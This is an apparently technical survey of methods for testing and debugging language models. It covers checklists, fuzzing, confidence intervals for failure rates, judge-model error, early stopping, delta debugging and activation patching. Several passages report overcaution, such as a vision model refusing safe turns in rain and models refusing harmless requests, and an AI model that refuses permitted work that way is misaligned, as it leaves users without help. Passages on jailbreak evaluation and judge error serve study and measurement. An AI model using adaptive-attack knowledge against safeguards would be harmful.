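The second and third types are metamorphic relations. The first needs an answer key, but templates make one easy to produce. For example, the template "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" produces sentences like "I didn't love the food". Five negations, ten verbs and twenty things give 1,000 sentences, and the tester can label them all negative without reading them.

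Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Changing the name of a place altered the result in 7% to 21% of tests. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three services failed 90% to 100% of the time. The services dated from 2019 and 2020, so these figures don't describe current models. The evidence for the method is less dated. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment model also found new bugs with it, although the model had already been tested extensively.

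A failed cell in the grid points to a particular weakness, such as handling negation poorly, so the result is easy to act on. But a checklist finds only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for.

### Fuzzing and guided search

Fuzzing looks for unexpected failures by altering inputs at random and running the system on the results. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, did this with synonyms, changes of tense and repeated words. Of 10,000 altered inputs for classification tasks, 1,589 caused a wrong classification, though some of these may be false alarms.

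Guided search, unlike random fuzzing, uses earlier results to choose new inputs. It treats testing as an optimisation problem and builds new inputs from those that came closest to causing a failure. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, applied it to chatbots that should refuse harmful requests, navigation assistants, and assistants that control a car's lights, windows and heating. Two of the five systems came from BMW.

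They described each navigation request by 13 features. Some concern the content, such as the type of cuisine or the minimum rating, and others the style, such as slang. The rest add disturbances, such as filler words or words replaced by others that sound the same. There are 11,664,000 combinations. At five seconds per test, the time that *STELLAR* (2026), an earlier version of the method, assumes, trying them all would take 675 days. The search instead had two hours, enough for about 900 tests, and worked as follows:

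1. The software picks 20 random combinations of features.
2. A language model turns each combination into a request, such as "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4."
3. The assistant responds. Software scores how well the suggested place fits the requested features, and a judge model scores the wording of the reply.
4. The software favours the combinations with the worst scores, exchanges features between them, changes a few at random, and repeats the process with the new requests.

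The software chooses the features each request should express, so it can check the assistant's answer against them without human labels. For example, if the features specify another cuisine and the assistant suggests a Chinese restaurant, the assistant has failed. This check works only if the written request matches its features. Two experts judged about 93.5% of a sample of 50 requests to be valid.

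A search of this kind can find the same weakness hundreds of times. To prevent this, Sorokin and colleagues kept an archive of earlier failures, rewarded requests that were unlike them, and regularly replaced some of the requests that had not failed with new ones. Over more than a million tests, guided search found substantially more failures than random testing in nearly all of the 18 combinations of system and model. It also did better than a systematic method designed to cover the combinations of any four features. When variety was rewarded, the search found fewer failures but more kinds of failure in all five systems. This is usually better for a developer, because hundreds of similar failures may have a single cause.

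Testers can also use the model's response to individual words to decide which word to change. Chen and Besenk masked each word in turn to see how much the model's output changed, then had a language model tone down or remove the most influential word. About 4.6% of these rewrites caused a failure and passed the filters, compared with 3.9% when they chose the word at random. The quality of the rewriting mattered more than the choice of word. Across both ways of choosing the word, rewriting by a language model produced such failures 4.3% of the time, compared with 1.5% for deleting the word.

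The share of tests that fail in a guided search is not an estimate of the failure rate in normal use, and the same is true when an adversary chooses the inputs.

### Coverage measures

In ordinary software, testers often measure what share of the program's lines their tests have run, since a test can't find a fault in a line that never runs. Neuron coverage applies the same idea to networks. In its simplest form, it is the share of neurons that at least one test activates beyond a threshold $t$:

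$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{x \in D} a_u(x) \ge t\right]$$

Here $U$ is the set of neurons, $D$ is the set of test inputs, and $a_u(x)$ is the activation of neuron $u$ on input $x$. The bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. Other versions divide each neuron's activation range into intervals, count unusually high or low activations, or use groups of neurons.

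The analogy between neuron coverage and coverage of program code is weak because every input passes through the whole network, so neuron coverage can reach its maximum quickly. With an activation threshold of 0.25, 5,000 ordinary inputs activated every neuron that Ren and colleagues measured in BERT, an early language model. Further tests could not raise the coverage, however many faults they found.

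To test whether coverage reflects the ability to find faults, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 inputs that the model had classified correctly. They then added either altered inputs that made the model fail or similarly altered inputs that left its answers unchanged. The inputs that caused failures raised coverage by only 0.32% more on average than the harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, coverage in BERT-style models rose by 2.6 points with the failure-causing inputs and 2.4 points with the harmless ones. High coverage therefore doesn't predict that a set of tests will find faults in language models, at least in the older ones studied, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters.

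Coverage tends to be higher when test inputs are more varied. In about 80% of comparisons, a varied set of inputs had higher coverage than sets made by altering a few inputs many times. In 30 of 33 comparisons, adding inputs from a second category raised coverage more than adding the same number from the first category. Low coverage can reveal a repetitive test set, but a tester can also measure variety from the text alone, as Sorokin and colleagues did, without access to the model's neurons.

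Coverage can also guide fuzzing. The fuzzer keeps each altered input that raises coverage and alters it further. On the classification tasks, random changes found 1,589 failures in 10,000 inputs, fuzzing guided by a single coverage measure found between 1,604 and 1,815, and fuzzing guided by three measures together found 2,045. Random changes would have needed about 2,900 more inputs to find 2,045 failures at the same rate. Computing the three measures took about 265 seconds for classification and more than two hours for text-generation tasks, so running more random tests may be a better use of the time.

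## Estimating how often a model fails

A guided search can show that a navigation assistant fails on some requests, but a company deciding whether to release it also needs to know how often it will fail. To estimate that, a tester specifies the population of inputs the estimate will cover, draws a random sample from it and counts the failures. The population might be last month's customer requests, or the same requests with typos in 10% of the words.

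NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second need a wider confidence interval, because a different sample of questions might have been easier or harder. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not over the wider population. Claims about robustness usually concern the wider population, but benchmark questions are seldom a random sample of what users ask, and no confidence interval can correct for that.

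### Counting failures in independent tests

Suppose that a model fails $k$ of $n$ independent tests. The standard exact interval for its failure rate, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$. At the 95% level, these limits solve

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.025$$

If the true rate were $p_L$, the chance of seeing $k$ or more failures would be only 2.5%, and if it were $p_U$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer would also be 2.5%. A tester who used this method many times would get an interval containing the true rate at least 95% of the time.

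With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the second equation shrinks to $(1-p_U)^n = 0.025$. For 300 tests,

$$p_U = 1 - 0.025^{1/300} \approx 0.012$$

A model that passes all 300 tests could still fail on up to about 1.2% of requests, or 12,000 failures for a service that handles a million requests a day. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 tests without a failure.

Even that would give no worst-case guarantee, because the interval does not rule out rare failing inputs. If a model fails on one in a trillion of the $10^{31}$ permitted versions of the median film review mentioned earlier, random tests will almost certainly miss the failures, but an adaptive attacker has $10^{19}$ of them to look for.

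### Repeated runs and related variants

Running the same prompt several times yields less information than running new prompts. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a randomly drawn question correctly. With $n$ questions and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the estimated accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}[p] + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right)$$

Asking each question again shrinks only the second term, which comes from chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and more answers can cut it by at most two thirds in total.

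Deterministic decoding removes the chance term, but Miller advises against using it for that purpose. In the same example, it turns every $p$ into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. It can also change the average accuracy. If $p$ is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across true-or-false questions, average accuracy is 67% with sampling and 75% with deterministic decoding.

Testers also need to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a published test with 4 failures in 328 prompts, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate. The developer sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report what share of them were bad, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive responses. If one bad response was enough to fail a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses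 were bad, or 0.2% to 1.2%.

Variants of one question also tend to succeed or fail together. If each question has $m$ variants and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, the usual correction divides the number of tests by the design effect:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 300 passed tests were ten variants of each of 30 questions. With $\rho = 0.5$, they are equivalent to about 55 independent tests, and the upper limit rises from 1.2% to about 6.5%. This is only an approximation, and a tester who has seen no failures can't estimate $\rho$ from the results. A cautious tester counts each question as one test, which gives a limit of 11.6%. A better design uses one variant of each of 300 different questions.

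The correction can be large. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on a set of arithmetic problems translated into several languages. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one set of 5,200 judged responses came from only eight prompts.

Clustering helps when the aim is to measure how much a perturbation reduces accuracy. If the tester runs clean and altered versions of the same questions and analyses the difference on each, question difficulty largely cancels out. However, adding questions does not reduce the effect of choices that stay fixed throughout the test, such as the temperature or the scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying these choices and reporting how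 much the result changes.

### From a graph of scenes to an interval

Writing down a distribution of realistic inputs is often harder than computing the interval. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, built a programming language for this purpose. A Lumos program describes possible situations as a graph, in which nodes stand for things or questions and edges connect those that belong together. One of their programs tests whether a vision-language model knows when a car should brake in the rain:

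1. The graph contains the car, a barrier, an empty road and the weather.
2. The program randomly places either the barrier or an empty road in front of the car, and adds rain.
3. A driving simulator turns this description into a picture, and the program attaches the question "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?"
4. The model answers. The program knows whether it placed a barrier, so it knows the right answer, and a simple text match serves as the judge.
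5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 independently, 200 times according to the paper, and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval from the number of right answers.

The same language can describe conversations, for example as random walks through a graph of related questions. Lumos can also work with BEAVER, a program that bounds the probability of a bad answer to a single prompt. In every case, the interval is valid only if the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. A judge model that remembers earlier cases would make the runs dependent, and updating the model halfway through the test would change the distribution.

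The table gives 95% intervals for the share of right answers from two small, old models.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |

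Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the Qwen model gives safe responses at most 10% of the time for right turns in rain. "Safe" is a questionable word here because the road was always clear, so the right answer was always "yes" and every failure was a refusal to turn. In the published example, the reason given for not turning was poor visibility. Such refusals are errors under the specification and would make a car useless in bad weather, but LLaVA's errors about stopping are more alarming. In one clear-weather scene, its response was to drive on towards a visible barrier.

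The sample size is also uncertain. Qwen's reported accuracy on right turns in clear weather was 83.2%, which isn't possible with 200 answers each marked right or wrong. Both of its right-turn intervals would fit 250 answers, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. More importantly, the intervals describe this simulator's scenes, with the probabilities the program assigned to them. They don't estimate how often either model would fail on real roads.

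### Errors made by the judge

In the driving test, the program knew the right answer. When a judge model marks free-form text instead, its mistakes bias the estimate. Let $R$ be the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR the share of acceptable outputs that it flags wrongly. The judge will then report a failure rate of

$$R_J = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,R$$

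Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs. If the model fails 1% of the time, the measured failure rate will be 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. If the model fails 60% of the time, the measured rate will be 56%, which is too low. A larger test doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't help much either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

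The remedy is to have people label a small random sample of outputs, compare the judge's verdicts with theirs, and solve the equation for $R$. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this into a test of whether the failure rate is below a chosen limit $R_0$. They first compute the rate $A$ that the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit, $A = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})R_0$. The model passes at the 5% error level if the judge's reported rate is below

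$$A - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n_J} + \frac{R_0^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{(1-R_0)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

Here $n_J$ is the number of outputs that only the judge labelled, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of failures and acceptable outputs in the human-labelled sample. The second and third terms under the root account for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

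If the same judge is used with a limit of 10%, 10,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels, of which 20 are failures, a model at the limit would have a reported failure rate of 13.5%. To pass, a model needs a reported rate below 10.8%. Nearly 80% of the variance under the root comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate and only about 4% from the 10,000 judged outputs, so human labels are the best use of any remaining money.

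Sometimes the judge isn't worth using. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when, in large samples, adding a judge makes the test more likely to pass a good model than using the human labels alone. If the model's true failure rate is 5%, the judge in this example doesn't meet the condition, but it would if it wrongly flagged only 1% of acceptable outputs.

Feng and colleagues describe their error control as guaranteed for finite samples, but their theorem allows an extra error that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare, which is often the case of most interest. The human-labelled sample must also resemble the outputs under test, because a judge's error rates can vary with the kind of text.

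Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, used five attack methods to collect responses from four open models to 100 harmful requests. People then labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and found that only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper accidentally swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) On a balanced subset, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Judges often made the same mistakes, so combining their verdicts did not solve the problem.

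The comparison with a coin flip is based on a sample that left out the many obvious refusals, and one judge had already misclassified every harmless response in the sample. The judges would presumably do much better on a random sample of all responses. The study also can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

Testers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any response to it as harmful, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of attempts. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of flagging each harmless response, 100 harmless responses will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. To correct for this, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each reported success rate by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful. In one comparison, this moved an attack that relies on many attempts from first place to last. The correction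 is rough, because an attack with several flagged responses is more likely to have succeeded than an attack with one. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request before declaring success.

### Reducing the average effect of noise

A tester who can sample perturbations can also use them to improve the model. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, observed that random changes to a prompt don't just scatter a model's scores around their original values. They often shift the average score too:

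$$\text{bias}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,[M_i(x+\delta)] - M_i(x)$$

Here $M_i$ is the score for answer $i$, $x$ is the network's internal representation of the clean prompt, and $\delta$ is the random change. Zhou and colleagues fit a linear formula that predicts the resulting shift in the score from the network's internal state, then subtract the prediction from the score. Fitting the formula requires pairs of clean and altered prompts but no correct answers, and the corrected model still needs only one forward pass.

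Smaller shifts also make it easier to give a statistical guarantee for an individual question. Let the margin be the lead of the right answer's score over its nearest rival. If perturbations reduce the margin by $\mu$ on average, with standard deviation $s$, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at least 90% of altered prompts will keep the right answer whenever

$$\text{clean margin} > \mu + \frac{s}{\sqrt{0.1}} \approx \mu + 3.16\,s$$

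A question with a margin of 4, an average loss of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 gets no certificate, because the required margin is 5.16. If debiasing cuts the average loss to 0.3, the required margin falls to 3.46 and the question is certified.

The tests used classification tasks in which the first token of the reply gives the answer. The table shows averages for changes in layout.

| Model | Accuracy lost to changes | Share of loss recovered | Effect on clean prompts | Certified before | Certified after |
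|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% | 8.9% | 36.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% | 9.4% | 55.7% |

The losses are larger than a random choice of tasks would show, because the study kept only tasks where perturbations had lowered accuracy by more than 1%. Debiasing is worthwhile if altered prompts are common, but it can greatly reduce accuracy on clean prompts. When the changes were typos, markup and invisible characters, it lowered Llama's accuracy on clean prompts by 16.4%. In early results on text generation, the effect depends on which layer is corrected. On GSM8K, a correction at layer 8 of the Qwen model recovered 69% of the lost accuracy, while one at layer 32 lowered accuracy further.

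The model may still correctly answer a question that has no certificate, because Chebyshev's inequality gives a conservative bound. Even when a question is certified, the model may fail on up to a tenth of its random variants.

### Stopping a test early

Tests cost money, so a tester may want to check the results along the way and stop once they look good enough. Doing this makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable. Suppose a model's true failure rate is exactly 1%, and the tester will certify it as below 1% if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is below 1%. A run of 299 tests without a failure is enough, and this happens by luck 5% of the time. If the tester responds to a single failure by extending the run to 473 tests, where one failure is still few enough to certify the model, the chance of a false certificate rises to 7.6%. Each further extension adds to this chance, and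 a tester who kept extending the run indefinitely would eventually certify the model.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), two ordinary methods for ranking models had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6% when the tester checked the results once, at a planned time. Repeated checks alone pushed the rates too high. A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a series of intervals that stay valid together at every sample size. The tester can then stop at any time, for any reason.

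One way to build such a sequence is to divide the permitted error among all possible stopping times. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the interval after $n$ tests extends on each side of the observed rate by

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The $\delta_n$ add up to the total error $\delta$. The resulting upper limit on the failure rate is easy to compute but very loose for rare failures. With $\delta = 0.05$ and no failures in 300 tests, it is 16%, compared with 1.2% for the Clopper-Pearson interval.

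Betting gives much tighter results. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on each test that the model will pass, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units, whenever it happens, therefore justifies certifying at the 5% error level that the failure rate is below 1%. A gambler who stakes everything each time reaches 20 after 299 straight passes, the same number the fixed test needs, but loses everything at the first failure. One who stakes half each time needs 595 passes, plus about 138 more for each failure.

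*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses bets of this kind to decide when to stop sampling answers to a question. The method certifies that a chosen answer is the one the model gives most often, not that it is right, and it works even if the tester doesn't know in advance which answers are possible.

Early stopping can greatly reduce the testing needed when many cases are clear-cut. *Rank Confidence Sequences* determined which of 395 language models belonged in the top three on MMLU with 6.2% of the full set of answers, because most models were far from the top.

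## Finding the cause of a failure

A measured failure rate shows how often a model goes wrong, but not what to change. To find that out, developers follow a sequence borrowed from ordinary software:

1. Reproduce the failure.
2. Shrink the input to the parts that matter.
3. Locate the stage at fault, such as the tokeniser, the network or the decoding settings.
4. Test the suspected cause by changing it and leaving everything else alone.
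5. Repair it.
6. Rerun the old tests and add new ones.

Sometimes the fault is in the test. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile et al., 2026) describes a benchmark on which several models failed the same questions. After the researchers re-examined the reference answers and brought the judge model closer to expert opinion, the correctness score of IBM's Granite-3.2-8B rose from 0.74 to 0.90.

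### Reproducing a failure that comes and goes

An ordinary program usually crashes every time it receives the input that triggers a bug. A language model that samples its tokens may fail on the same prompt in only three runs out of ten, so the developer needs nine runs for a 96% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The developer should also record the full prompt, the model version, the decoding settings and the seed of the random number generator.

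Some variation remains even with deterministic decoding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison, 2025) traces this mainly to server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together. The size of this batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the order matter. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 gives 101. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, such a difference can decide which one the model writes. A developer who runs the model privately can fix the batch size, but a customer of a commercial service usually can't.

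### Shrinking the input

Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt developed for ordinary software, removes parts of an input and keeps each removal that leaves the failure in place. Suppose a museum's assistant answers English questions in French, and its prompt contains eight instructions:

1. Answer visitors' questions.
2. The museum is in Lyon.
3. It opens at nine.
4. Tickets cost 12 euros.
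5. Keep replies short.
6. Write like a local.
7. Avoid politics.
8. Mention the café.

Assume that the assistant replies in French whenever instructions 2 and 6 are both present, and never otherwise. The search then goes as follows.

| Instructions left | Removals tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–4, then 5–8 | Each removal stops the failure, so the software tries smaller blocks |
| 1–8 | 1–2, then 3–4 | The failure survives without 3–4 |
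| 1, 2, 5–8 | 1–2, then 5–6, then 7–8 | The failure survives without 7–8 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1–2, then 5–6 | Each removal stops the failure, so the software tries single instructions |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 | The failure survives without 1 |
| 2, 5, 6 | 2, then 5 | The failure survives without 5 |
| 2, 6 | 2, then 6 | Each removal stops the failure, so the search ends |

This takes 14 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 256. The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining part stops the failure. It isn't necessarily the smallest failing prompt, or the only one.

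Sampling makes each test unreliable. If the assistant replies in French only 30% of the time, a single run will often miss the failure, and the software will keep an instruction it could have dropped. Even with nine runs per test, there is a 15% chance of missing the failure in at least one of the four tests where a removal should succeed. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, therefore rerun each promising reduction and mark it "unresolved" if the result doesn't repeat. They used delta debugging in reverse, to find which parts of a worked example a model needs to keep succeeding. On average, six models still succeeded with 65% of the example's characters removed. But passing twice is weak evidence that a reduction is safe. When the team ran each shortened example ten more times, only four models matched their original output every time at a temperature of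 0, and only three at 0.5.

A shortened input can also fail for a different reason from the original. To avoid this, *SEDCoT* (2026), a method for translating old COBOL programs, uses the full failing input in its early rounds of repair and shrinks it only in the last. A more specific test also helps. In the museum example, "the reply is in French" is a better test than "the reply is bad", which would also accept a prompt that fails because the opening hours are missing.

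Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, applied delta debugging to harmless requests that models refuse. Their software removes whole sentences first and then single words, and it averaged about 11 model calls per prompt on one benchmark and 18 on another. It reduced "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to "kill", which points to a plausible cause. It also reduced a request for a misleading email "for a security awareness training exercise" to "create misleading". This result is less informative because the model's original fault was giving too little weight to the context that made the request harmless, and the software deleted that context. Zhou and colleagues describe such a fragment as a sufficient trigger, not the unique root cause.

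### Software faults and learned faults

A short failing input makes it easier to test each stage separately. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes changing one stage at a time and measuring how much the error rate falls. The table adapts this method to the most commonly suspected causes.

| Suspected fault | Test |
|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Compare the tokens with those from the developer's own tokeniser |
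| Numerical computation | Rerun with more precise numbers and a fixed batch size |
| Decoding settings | Keep the token scores and change only the rule for choosing a token |
| Surrounding software | Inspect the exact text that reaches the model, and run the same parameters in another program |

If the failure persists through all four tests, the model probably learned it. If the model's outputs are sampled, the developer has to compare failure rates over many runs, because one success after a change may be luck.

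Software faults are common among people who run open models themselves. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, classified 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing software. In 239 of them, the model ran but gave incorrect output, most often meaningless or repetitive text. These were the causes:

| Cause | Cases | Share |
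|---|---|---|
| Incompatible software versions or systems | 67 | 28.0% |
| Wrong settings | 63 | 26.4% |
| Tokeniser and text-processing defects | 41 | 17.2% |
| Reduced numerical precision and related errors | 35 | 14.6% |
| Defects in the model's core code | 22 | 9.2% |
| Other | 11 | 4.6% |

Most of the tokeniser and text-processing defects in the full set of reports involved control tokens, which mark boundaries such as the start of a user's turn. If the software leaves one out, the model may run past the end of its answer or misread who is speaking. Numerical faults can also have simple causes. The formula for token probabilities divides each score by the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.0001 a score of 20 becomes 200,000, which is more than a common 16-bit number format can hold.

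Yu and colleagues found that 41 of 51 tokeniser defects produced incorrect output instead of a crash or some other symptom, and they call such output a distinctive signature of these defects. But software versions and settings each account for more cases of incorrect output than tokeniser defects do, so someone who sees it should check those first. The study can't show how often wrong answers in general come from software, because people use GitHub mainly to report software problems and the classification has no category for learned behaviour.

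Learned faults can have equally concrete causes. Shbita and colleagues found that Granite-3.3-8B often got the indentation wrong when it filled a gap in a program. Programs in its training data had been cut at logical boundaries, so the missing pieces rarely contained indentation. After the team cut programs at random points and trained on the result, the share of single-line gaps filled correctly on the first attempt rose from 15% to 72%. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the 15% comes from the instruction-tuned model and the 72% from a newly trained version of the base model, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

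### Replacing values inside the network

When the fault lies in the network itself, activation patching can help locate it. It requires access to the model's internal values and a pair of similar inputs, one that succeeds and one that fails. For example, a model may identify "a young swan" as a cygnet but fail on "a youneg swan":

1. Run the model on the correct text and save its internal values, or activations.
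2. Run it on the misspelt text and record the probability of "cygnet".
3. Run it on the misspelt text again, but at one layer and one token position, replace the activation with the saved one.
4. See how much of the lost probability returns, and repeat for other layers and positions.

Suppose the probability of "cygnet" is 0.80 in the successful run, 0.10 in the failed one and 0.66 after the replacement. The replacement recovers $(0.66-0.10)/(0.80-0.10)$, or 80%, of the lost probability. Comparing probabilities avoids the randomness of sampled answers.

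A recovered answer shows that the replacement value contained enough information to correct the output in that run, but the fault may have begun elsewhere. For example, replacing everything in the final layer always restores the successful run's prediction, because it discards whatever went wrong earlier. Boman notes that a reduced error shows that the system is sensitive to an intervention at a stage, not that the stage is the only root cause. A patch that recovers nothing is also inconclusive, because the model may need two values at once. This may explain why most models did worse when Zhu and colleagues restored clean attention to misspelt problems.

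To strengthen the evidence, the developer can copy the failed run's value into the successful run and see whether the failure appears. The developer can also patch in a value from an unrelated input to test whether just any disturbance would have had the same effect. The finding should hold for many pairs of inputs, too. As in the attention experiment, positions in the two texts correspond only roughly if the texts differ in length.

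### Changing one step of an agent's work

An agent may take dozens of steps before it gives a wrong answer. Reading the log is a poor way to find the faulty one. In a 2025 benchmark that Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, cite, leading models picked out the right step in only 14.2% of cases. CausalFlow instead changes a step and reruns what follows:

1. Record each step of the failed run and which earlier steps it depends on.
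2. For one step, have a language model write three slightly corrected versions.
3. Substitute each version, leave the earlier steps alone and redo the later ones.
4. Mark the step as responsible if at least one version leads to success.
5. Do the same for the other steps, and prefer the successful correction that changes the fewest words.

In symbols, the score of step $s_i$ is

$$\text{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k}\; \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the run succeeds with } s_i \text{ replaced by } s_i^{(k)}\right]$$

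where $k$ numbers the corrected versions.

Suppose an agent must calculate the price of a £40 coat with 20% off and £5 delivery. It mistakenly subtracts £20, adds £5 and answers £25. If CausalFlow corrects the discount to £8 and reruns the addition, the answer becomes the correct £37. But changing only the delivery charge, to £17, would also produce £37, so a step can receive a score of 1 without having caused the failure.

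Bonagiri and colleagues report that CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The table compares CausalFlow with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer.

| Task | CausalFlow | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 52.4% | 2.9% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 41.2% | 80.3% |
| Difficult web searches (SealQA Hard) | 21.9% | 16.7% |
| Medical web searches (MedBrowseComp) | 44.5% | 3.8% |

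These figures overstate how well the method works, for several reasons. On the web tasks, CausalFlow had a language model predict whether the changed run would have succeeded, instead of actually rerunning the later steps. A manual check of 30 repairs per task found that about one in ten was wrong on SealQA Hard and one in seven on MedBrowseComp. The model that wrote the corrections also saw the reference answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered the repair rate on SealQA Hard by 21 points. If that drop comes from the same runs as the 21.9% in the table, almost none of the 21.9% would remain. On GSM8K, recording the steps in a fixed format had lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%.

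A rerun can also succeed by chance, even if the suspected step was fine. If rerunning the rest of a task unchanged succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of three attempts will succeed with probability $1-0.8^3$, or 49%. Rerunning the later steps the same number of times with the original step in place controls for this. Bonagiri and colleagues instead set the repair rate of an unaided agent to zero by definition, so their comparison doesn't show how many failures a plain retry would have fixed.

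### When the interpretability tool is fragile

Developers can also look for the cause of a failure inside the network. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to stand in for part of the model. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the internal state at one layer, and a transcoder imitates the layer's main calculation on each token. Both have units called features, only a few of which are active at a time, and software gives each feature a label, such as "mold growth". The labels are informative only if the second network behaves like the part of the model it replaces.

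Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the same features stay active when a sentence is reworded. They took the 20 strongest features before and after each change and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The table gives this overlap, averaged over layers, for some of the models. A value of 1 means all 20 features stayed the same.

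| Model and tool | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.78 means that about 17 or 18 of the 20 features remained, while 0.37 means about 11. Small paraphrases therefore change the display by very different amounts. Ladner and Althoff emphasise drops of 73% for one synonym and 95% for a full paraphrase, but these come from the worst layer of the worst combination.

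In their most striking example, features about biology disappear when a synonym replaces one word in a request. This example is also weaker than it looks because, according to the appendix, the team found it by searching among internal states that lie between those of the reworded sentences, and there may be no actual sentence that produces the state they found.

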